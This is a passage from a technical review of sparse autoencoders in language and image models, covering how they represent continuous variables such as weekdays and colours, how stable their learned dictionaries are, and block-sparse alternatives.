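Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five types: standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, with 64, 128 or 256 active per token. The standard SAEs had different penalty weights instead of fixed sparsity levels.

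The study covered only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, 16 of the 25 listed. None of the wider TopK or BatchTopK SAEs met this threshold, so the results give little evidence of how width affects those two types.

The test data covered nine variables, including 420 prompts about weekdays, 199 about years and roughly 900 about colours given as hex codes. For each variable, the researchers selected latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Two latents would have been enough if an SAE had captured a circle, but the variance explained levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. The researchers conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.

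This result averages over all the variables and SAE types, so it could hide a type that captured one of the variables. The prompts also vary in other ways, such as the time of day included in each weekday prompt. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied similar prompts in the same model and found that clock time produced the largest variation, in a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays. An SAE would need extra latents for the time even if it had captured the weekdays perfectly, so some of the apparent dilution may come from a second variable.

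### Years, weekdays and colours

In most of the SAEs, some latents for years fired on years with a particular last digit, while others fired on a particular decade. The year 1997 could activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1990s. Ten last-digit latents and twenty decade latents would be enough to tell 200 years apart.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the curve for years as a helix. If it makes one turn every ten years, all years with the same last digit lie at the same angle, and a single direction can pick them out. This could explain why one latent fires on years ending in 7, which seems at odds with tiling because those years are scattered across the whole range.

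Separate evidence suggests that the period of ten comes from the model rather than the SAE. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents sums with components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and that changing these components changed its answers. They found the components with probes, which do not depend on an SAE's sparsity objective. The last-digit latents may also have a simpler explanation. The activation vectors come from the last token of each prompt, and if that token is only the final digit of the year, the latents may just be responding to the token.

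For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the circle and coloured each one by its most active latent. The latents divided the space by weekday in all the SAEs, but the borders depended on the SAE type. TopK SAEs produced wedges and L1 SAEs produced straight borders, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts. Since the language model was the same, the shape of these regions must come from the SAE.

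Latents for colours varied in how narrowly they responded to hue. For temperature, Goodfire reports that two latents at opposite ends of the curve were automatically labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label is reasonable on its own, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

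Plotting the weekdays gives seven clusters, and the researcher adds the curve through them. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between the clusters represent anything in the model. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average vectors, moved the activation vector along it in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the effect on later layers and on the output.

Along the curve, the output changed slowly near each weekday and rapidly in between. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each weekday, like the spokes of a wheel.

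Gupta and colleagues then looked for what the gaps between weekdays could represent, first testing the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral 7B that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, and took this as a sign of continuity. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama, but it was at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring weekdays. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step along the separate clock-time direction changed it by one to two hours.

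Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also left the gaps empty. The vectors stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as the uncertainty grew. Ordinary web text produced a wide scatter of points, but most of the scatter disappeared when the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven weekdays, leaving seven clusters.

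Other work had found that steering changes the model's output smoothly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), by Daniel Wurgaft, Can Rager and colleagues, reports that distances along the curve match differences in the output. According to Gupta and colleagues, steering along the weekday curve has this smooth effect only near the output, where few layers remain to amplify or suppress differences. Bhalla and colleagues moved vectors from Wednesday to Thursday in layer 19, which lies between the early and late layers that Gupta and colleagues tested.

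If the model does have seven separate weekday states, an SAE with one latent per weekday describes it well. The division into seven would come from the model rather than the SAE, so it would be misleading to describe the latents as tiling a continuous circle. The distance along each weekday's direction would be an intensity, as in the older picture of one direction per concept.

Gupta and colleagues are cautious about generalising from weekdays, because they take only seven values and so may be more discrete than colour or temperature, which the study did not test. The presence of weekday names among the possible output tokens also accounts for much, but not all, of the uneven sensitivity.

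### Grouping latents by when they fire

If many latents share one manifold, researchers need a way to find the latents that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It ignores how strongly latents fire. Each latent $i$ has a state $s_i$, which is $+1$ if it is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

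$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. With only two latents, it has a simple formula:

$$J = \frac14 \ln \frac{n_{\text{both}} \cdot n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{first only}} \cdot n_{\text{second only}}},$$

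where each $n$ is a number of inputs. In the following made-up cases, each latent fires on 500 of 10,000 inputs.

| Relation between the latents | Both fire | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same captured manifold | 400 | 100 | 100 | 9,400 | 1.48 |
| Unrelated | 25 | 475 | 475 | 9,025 | 0 |
| Two tiles of one manifold | 1 | 499 | 499 | 9,001 | −0.83 |

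With more latents, each coupling measures the link between two of them after accounting for all the others. If latents A and C fire together only because both tend to fire with B, their coupling is zero even though their activations are correlated.

The signs of the couplings indicate the regime: mostly positive within a captured manifold, mostly negative in shattering and mixed in dilution. An algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, so it can in principle find both captured and tiled manifolds. Dilution is harder to detect because the groups are less distinct, and Bhalla and colleagues add a check that each group's activations vary mainly along a few directions.

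It takes a lot of data to detect that two rare latents exclude each other. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in a thousand, they fire together on about one in a million. Even if two latents this rare never fired together in several million tokens, that would be only moderate evidence that they exclude each other.

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity between latents. Couplings separated the manifolds clearly, as did the probability that one latent fires given that another does. The cosine similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, did not separate them clearly. Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents which capture a manifold can be perpendicular, and that tiles for different regions needn't point in similar directions.

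The comparison is very small. It used three latents from each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), which gives 36 pairs, only nine of them within a manifold. The researchers judged the results by whether a plot of the similarities showed clear blocks.

The way they chose the latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If they selected latents as in their capture test, they added at each step the latent that best explained what the previous ones had missed. On the ring of 24, this picks a latent at 0° and then one at 90°, which have a cosine similarity of zero. Clustering the whole dictionary by cosine similarity would still connect these two through the latents between them, which are spaced only 15° apart.

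Cosine clustering can work even without a dense ring. On the weekday circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighbouring days and $-0.90$ for days three apart. If all seven directions also share a perpendicular component as long as the circle's radius, these values rise to 0.81 and 0.05. The intensity direction that Engels and colleagues found may have helped group their weekday latents in this way. Their success with three calendar variables doesn't contradict a failure elsewhere, because they had no list of true manifolds and so couldn't count the ones they missed.

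Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which latents to look for. It found groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. They did not report how many groups had no clear meaning or test whether the model uses the new one. They call this kind of regrouping possible but unreliable, and a workaround until better methods exist.

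Most of the researchers on the study work at Goodfire, whose post about it mentions new architectures in development for finding manifolds. The company therefore has an interest in concluding that ordinary SAEs are poorly suited to the task. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the finding of dilution would be stronger if a group without that interest repeated it. Several of the researchers also worked on *Arithmetic in the Wild* and the steering study, so those papers are not independent checks.

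### Steering and unstable dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain two known problems with SAEs. One is that steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activation vectors, is often ineffective or unpredictable. They suggest this happens because a step along one latent's direction leaves the manifold.

The weekday circle shows how this could happen. If Monday and Tuesday are points at distance 1 from the centre and 51° apart, adding Tuesday's direction to the Monday point gives a vector of length 1.8 pointing halfway between the two days. Reaching Tuesday would also require removing Monday's direction.

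However, the study includes no experiments that steer with single latents, so this remains an inference. Its steering followed straight lines between the centres of neighbouring clusters. These lines cut slightly inside the circle, but the output still changed smoothly, so small departures from the curve seem to do little harm.

The second problem is that SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different sets of tiles can cover one manifold equally well. When they compared their SAEs, the decoder directions matched poorly, but the activations on points from a single manifold matched well. These SAEs differed in design, so the comparison doesn't show how much changes when researchers retrain the same design from a new random start.

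Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, question how unstable dictionaries really are. They propose that a model has a fixed set of one-dimensional features, and that wider SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five wider dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. When they varied the training data instead of the width, 26% to 59% of latents matched across pairs of SAEs. Neither result is specific to manifolds, so the latents without a match may mostly be the ones that tile continuous variables.

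## Retrained dictionaries and random networks: do the latents belong to the model?

Researchers use four tests to decide whether a latent corresponds to something in the language model. The latent should reappear when they retrain the SAE from a different random start, and also when they make the dictionary wider or narrower. It should be missing from an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Changing activation vectors along the latent's direction should change the model's behaviour in the way its description implies.

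A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a latent that reappears when the dictionary is retrained from a different random start is not an accident of that start, but it may still be a pattern that the sparsity objective produces every time.

### The same data, a different random start

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

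Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to match them between the two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which matches latents one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

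Two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one still appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Some latents without a partner had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description picked out the texts on which it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A second training run may therefore not find the same latent, even if its label is convincing.

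Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation vectors, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. They find that the overlap between retrained dictionaries falls as the dictionaries get wider and rises with longer training.

An SAE's latents also depend on how much data it was trained on, and they can keep changing long after it reconstructs well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed well after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of their latents closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million. The share rose to 29% at 50 million tokens.

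Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

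The stable latents contributed more to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions than the unstable ones did. They fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable latents, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

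The proportions depend on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | L0 | Unstable latents | Stable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 89.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 9.7% | 52.3% | 89.2% |

All four rows describe the same layer of the same network, so the differences come from the SAEs. The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible latents, perhaps for the same reason it made runs agree in GPT-2 when massive activations allowed many equally good solutions. But it also distorts latent activations the most. It shrinks them in every run, so a latent that reappears in every run can still have activations that are too small.

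More training reduces the disagreement but does not eliminate it. As training tokens in the main TopK setup increased from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell and levelled off at about 8%.

### When many tilings are equally good

Two runs could also learn different latents for a curve that is really there, because any rotation of a ring of tiles fits a circle equally well. Paulo and Belrose mention a related possibility, that different runs find different linear approximations of the same nonlinear feature.

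More data wouldn't fix this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents. The rotated rings break one of these conditions, which is that all the best solutions to the training objective contain the same latents, apart from their order.

However, rotated rings on a flat circle can't explain the low overlap, because the usual threshold would count them as matching. That threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, allows an angle of up to 45.6° between two directions. Two evenly spaced rings with the same number of latents are misaligned by at most half a step.

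| Latents in each ring | Largest mismatch | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 7 | 25.7° | 0.90 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.99 |

The explanation works better for manifolds with more dimensions. Six latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space leave some directions with a similarity of only 0.58 to the nearest latent, so a rotated set of latents from another run could fail to match them. Runs could also disagree on a circle if each run mixes different additional features into the circle's latents.

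For continuous variables, the threshold is too lenient. In a ring of 24 evenly spaced latents, two that are three steps apart differ by 45° and count as the same. If only the latent nearest to each point fires, the two never fire on the same point. A high proportion of shared latents therefore doesn't show that two dictionaries divide a curve in the same places.

If the runs tile the same curve differently, groups of latents should match across runs even when individual latents don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the latents recur across seeds, but that broader clusters of related latents may be more consistent.

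Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this prediction. They took all the unstable latents in each run and compared the spaces their decoder directions span. The main directions from one run closely approximated the unstable latents of other runs. The runs seem to have learned different latents within a shared subspace.

That region is much larger than a curve. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the latents use, was about 60% of the full space's dimension. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length on average. The unstable latents come from many unrelated concepts, so the result doesn't show that the latents for any one variable match as a group.

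Their synthetic test is closer to the case of a circle. They built each data point in 32 dimensions by adding 8 of 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This suggests that the SAEs didn't learn neat rings, since those would have passed the 0.7 threshold. However, the 20 directions had fixed strengths and weren't samples from a continuous curve.

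None of these studies compares the latents for one labelled variable across retrained copies of the same SAE. Bhalla and colleagues found that activations on single manifolds agreed better across SAEs than decoder directions did, but the SAEs they compared differed in design. A direct test would be to retrain one design many times and select the latents for weekdays or character counts in each run. If the explanation is right, the selected latents should together reconstruct the same curve in every run but divide it at different points.

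Character counts would make a useful contrast. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes the ranges in Haiku. If so, the borders of those ranges should not move. Agreement between groups would be weaker evidence for the latents, because principal component analysis would also find the same plane every time without using any latents.

### Wider dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares dictionaries of different widths by moving latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, a technique called stitching. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent repeats information the narrower SAE already had, and it should replace the similar latents there instead.

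Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used decoder similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the narrower SAE tended to be new. Between the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, they found 657 latents below this threshold. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the narrower SAE had similarities of only about 0.3.

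So far, this is consistent with a fixed list of features that wider SAEs recover more fully. But some latents in the wider SAEs each resembled several latents from narrower SAEs, as if combining them.

The paper illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every combination, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. A wider dictionary can therefore become sparser by replacing latents for simple features with latents for their combinations.

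To look for combinations in real dictionaries, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 decoder directions from GPT-2. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of parts that included science, famous people and Germany. A language model given only descriptions of the parts chose the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and its own sparsity objective may affect which parts it finds.

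Peng and colleagues, whose latents mostly reappeared in wider dictionaries, make the strongest case that a model has a fixed list of features. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ features and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size can describe every vector exactly with at most $K$ active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ active latents for some vectors.

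Their theory also predicts that general latents that disappear as a dictionary widens should return once it is wide enough. They found an example in text-embedding models. The table shows how often a latent for words beginning with "a" fired on words with three specific beginnings.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
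| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of these words instead. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the narrower SAEs use as many active latents as the widest one. Some of the instability across widths may therefore come from allowing too few active latents.

The theory's guarantees don't extend to a continuous variable on a circle. They require small groups of directions to be linearly independent, which excludes a tiled circle because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Recovering features from data also requires each feature to occur sometimes without each of the others. A captured circle fails this condition because its two coordinates always occur together.

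Peng and colleagues suggest that curves fit their theory because one-dimensional features with correlated strengths can produce them. As evidence, they found small groups of latents that recover curves for dates and colours. If they are right, these latents should be stable across widths and seeds, unlike latents that tile a circle arbitrarily. The retraining experiment on a single variable could distinguish the two accounts.

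### Strengths when features occur together

Even if latents match the model's features, their activations may not. One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose a general feature G, such as "city", is present whenever a specific feature C, such as "Paris", is present. Let their strengths be $g$ and $c$ and their directions $d_G$ and $d_C$. Then for any number $\mu$,

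$$g\,d_G + c\,d_C = (g - \mu c)\,d_G + c\,(d_C + \mu d_G).$$

An SAE can therefore reconstruct the activation vector exactly if it moves some of the general direction into the specific latent and lowers the general latent's activation to compensate. Take $\mu = 1$, two directions at right angles, and a general feature that always has strength 1:

| Strength of the specific feature | General latent without absorption | General latent with absorption | L1 sum without | L1 sum with |
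|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

The general latent weakens and finally stops firing, although its feature hasn't changed. An L1 penalty falls at every step of this shift. An L0 penalty falls only in the last row, where one latent is active instead of two. A plot of the general latent across many texts would show graded values that the specific feature created.

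Peng and colleagues use the same identity with the opposite sign because they allow the specific feature to be stronger than the general one, in which case the subtraction could give a negative activation. In their version, the general latent's activation is too high instead of too low, but both latents still fire on exactly the inputs where their features are present. For hierarchical features, their theorem can therefore guarantee when a latent fires, but not how strongly.

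Researchers disagree about whether wider dictionaries solve the problem. Bal cites work by Chanin and colleagues in which changing the width or sparsity didn't remove absorption, but the latent for words beginning with "a" recovered at the largest width.

A dictionary with too few latents has a related problem called feature hedging, in which one latent mixes features that often occur together. Suppose feature A has strength 1 on every input, feature B has strength 1 on half of them, and the dictionary has only one latent for both. If their directions are perpendicular, the latent direction with the lowest squared error is $0.85\,d_A + 0.53\,d_B$. The latent's activation is then 0.85 when A occurs alone and 1.38 when both occur, a difference due entirely to B, since A's strength is 1 in both cases.

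### A network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several versions that had random weights. Some of these had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model. As another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

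For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions and then used them to judge whether marked words activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. With the noise inputs, scores were close to chance.

The likely reason is that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. Each word is absent from most text, and the network gives it a consistent vector. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a weight matrix gives a sum of the same number of transformed directions, so an SAE can still find latents that respond to particular words. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make data sparser, but they don't claim to know which effect matters more.

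The latents did differ, however, in that those from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the scores and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Retraining the autoencoder separates trained networks from random ones more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable and most rarely reappeared. The trained GPT-2 had a large group of stable latents over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Descriptions of the random network's unstable latents could still score highly.

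For a continuous variable, comparison with a random network can show whether training produced the curve, but not whether the SAE divided it into ranges. An untrained model hasn't learned to count characters, so an SAE trained on it should have no latents for ranges such as "35 to 55 characters", even if the SAE alone set the borders between those ranges in the trained model. Testing the borders requires data that contain a smooth curve with no divisions, like the circles on which Michaud and colleagues trained their SAEs.

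### What interventions can show

Bal tested whether the toy network with 22 represented features causally uses the latents. For each feature, he found the latent with the most similar decoder direction. He presented the feature alone, set the latent to zero and measured how much the feature's output fell relative to the average change in the other outputs. He then presented inputs without the feature and pushed the activation vector along the latent's direction.

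The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features were "causally inert", meaning that the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. This figure comes from a deliberately poor TopK SAE, in which 17 of all 22 pairs were inert, including pairs with low similarity. The paper identifies only one of the 17 as meeting its usual standard for recovery, a similarity of at least 0.90. In the Linux and Windows runs described earlier, only about a fifth of the features that met this standard were inert.

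In the good SAE, with $k = 4$, removing a matching latent typically affected its own feature over 100 times as much as the others. But for 2 of the 22 features, the matching latent never fired, despite a similarity above 0.999.

Both cases involved features that point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had the same best-matching latent because the comparison ignored the sign of the similarity. This latent fired on every input with feature 1 and never on feature 8. Removing it had no effect on feature 8, but subtracting its direction raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as the others'.

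Bal says feature 8 can be steered but not monitored through this latent. The claim about monitoring may depend on how he matched latents to features. An SAE can only add positive amounts of its decoder directions, so a latent pointing away from feature 8 can't represent it. If the SAE reconstructs feature 8 in proportion to its strength, it must use other latents, which matching by signed similarity might find. The toy network does use feature 8, so the latent is inert because of a failure in the SAE or the matching.

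The same problem could affect a quantity that takes both positive and negative values along one line. A latent covers only one side, so a researcher who plots it alone will see zero for half the range.

Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. He estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't, and lowered the similarity threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts matched a latent, and one of those latents never fired. Removing a matched latent typically affected its own concept 1.6 times as much as the other concepts, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3. That interval includes 1, which would mean no specific effect, so the seven latents give little evidence either way.

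A strong steering effect wouldn't show whether a tile of a curve belongs to the model, either. A push 15° away from a direction the model uses still has 97% as much effect along that direction, so a slightly rotated ring of tiles could do about as well in a steering test. The interventions on Haiku's counting curve also leave the question open, since they changed the count without using the latents.

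### Gradual change and sudden jumps

An SAE encoder that removes weak activations, as in gated SAEs, can make a smooth change look like a jump. So if an SAE trained on a model that reconstructs 3D shapes has latents that are almost always either off or strongly active, that doesn't by itself show that the model moves between discrete states.

Changing the threshold can help distinguish the two cases. In this made-up example, someone lengthens a table's legs in six equal steps. The first three rows describe a model that represents the change gradually, and the last three describe a model whose representation jumps.

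| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual strength in the model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Latent with threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Latent with threshold 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Sudden change in the model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Latent with threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
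| Latent with threshold 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a threshold of 0.7, both latents switch on at step 4. When the threshold drops to 0.3, the jump moves to step 2 in the gradual model and stays at step 4 in the other. Researchers can also bypass the encoder and project the activation vectors onto the latent's decoder direction. If the projections rise smoothly while the latent jumps, the jump comes from the SAE.

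Retraining alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because an SAE with the same sparsity setting could produce a similar gap every time. A better control is to train the same type of SAE on artificial vectors whose strengths vary smoothly. If that SAE also produces nearly all-or-nothing latents, finding such latents in the 3D model is weak evidence for discrete states.

Researchers could test the model without relying on the encoder by scaling the latent's contribution from zero to full strength in small steps and measuring the reconstructed shape. A sudden change in the shape would have to come from the model's later layers. But those layers might respond abruptly to a quantity that the earlier layer represents smoothly, so the direct readings from the earlier layer are still necessary.

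## Block-sparse dictionaries: one unit for a whole continuous variable

An SAE needs several latents to represent a circle. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), most of them at Goodfire, build dictionaries from a larger unit called a block, which is a small group of directions that switch on and off together. Sparsity limits the number of active blocks, but the coefficients within an active block can take any values, including negative ones. The researchers call these dictionaries block-sparse featurizers (BSFs).

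### How a block works

Each block $g$ has $b$ decoder directions, which form the rows of a matrix $D_g$, and $b$ coefficients $z_g$. The reconstruction adds up the blocks' contributions, and the ideal coefficients minimise the error plus a fixed cost for each active block:

$$\hat x = \sum_g z_g D_g, \qquad \min_z\ \tfrac12\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}.$$

The last term counts the blocks whose coefficients aren't all zero. Fel and colleagues test three encoders that approximate the ideal coefficients:

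$$z = \begin{cases} \Pi_k(xW + \beta) & \text{vanilla} \\ \Pi_k(s\,xD^\top) & \text{Grassmannian} \\ \mathrm{sh}_\theta(xW + \beta) & \text{Group Lasso} \end{cases}$$

The operator $\Pi_k$ applies TopK to blocks, keeping the $k$ blocks with the longest coefficient vectors and setting the rest to zero. The vanilla version learns separate encoder weights $W$ and biases $\beta$. The Grassmannian version keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and also uses them as the encoder, with one learned scale factor $s$.

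The Group Lasso version has a penalty on the lengths of the coefficient vectors, and its encoder shortens each vector by a learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(z)_g = \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g\rVert_2},\ 0\right) z_g.$$

This version therefore still shrinks intensities, but it does not change positions. In the earlier example of a point with true strengths 4 and 1, subtracting 0.512 from each latent moved the angle from 14° to 8°. A block with $\theta = 0.512$ instead multiplies both coefficients by 0.876, giving 3.50 and 0.88, so the angle stays at 14°.

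### Length and angle

Suppose a block has two perpendicular directions that span the plane of the weekday circle. For a day at angle $\theta$ and radius $r$, its coefficients are

$$z_g = (r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta).$$

The block's two activations form a vector whose length $r$ is the intensity and whose angle $\theta$ is the position. A single latent pointing at Monday gives 1.00 both for a Monday with $r = 1$ and for a Tuesday with $r = 1.6$. The block gives $(1.00,\ 0)$ for the Monday and $(1.00,\ 1.25)$ for the Tuesday, which determines both the day and the intensity.

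Whether the block fires depends only on the length, so every day at a given radius has the same chance of activating it. A ReLU would undo this by restricting the block to the quarter of the plane where both coefficients are positive.

The individual coefficients have no fixed meaning. Rotating both decoder directions by 20° and adjusting the coefficients to match gives the same reconstruction, so training does not determine the angle at which Monday appears. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis to each block's contributions and read positions along the resulting axes.

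They read the length as how strongly a concept is present. This works for a circle centred on the origin, but not for every manifold. If a variable runs along a line from $-1$ to $1$, the length is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, so the block looks inactive when the variable has a middling value.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data built from 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half were straight segments and half were curved manifolds such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of four features, without noise. They matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence, then measured how much of the feature's contribution that block reconstructed.

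The three BSFs reached an average $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.99 for a reconstruction using the true subspaces. A TopK SAE reached about 0.53, even though the researchers chose the best-fitting latents for each feature. They chose as many latents as the feature had dimensions, so a circle got two. Two would have been enough to capture the circle because this SAE allowed negative activations.

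The score measures whether a few latents are enough, so an SAE that tiles a circle can reconstruct it almost perfectly and still score badly. The data also fit the BSFs' assumptions exactly, since each point is a sum of features from small subspaces.

Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a similar test at Columbia University, independently of Goodfire, in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026). They compared the Grassmannian version, with 256 blocks of three directions, to an SAE with the same number of parameters. After training, they also grouped the SAE's latents by when they fired. In a second dataset, some features tended to occur together.

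| Method | $R^2$, independent features | $R^2$, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, first grouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, second grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks again scored higher than the SAE's latents, but the gap was much smaller once those latents were grouped. The BSF also scored lower than in the original test, perhaps because Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings from a sweep.

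### Results on image models

Fel and colleagues trained BSFs on DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so the researchers compared block sizes by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to identify the active units and to encode their coefficients, the remaining error and the dictionary.

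Blocks save the most bits in identifying which units are active. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same total number of directions and active coefficients has 48 active latents out of 24,576, and identifying them takes about 497 bits.

At an error of 20%, the Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than an SAE at every width and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions did best. The advantage is less consistent for the vanilla version, because its best block size ranged from one to three and a block of one is just a latent. They caution that the differences between nearby block sizes are small.

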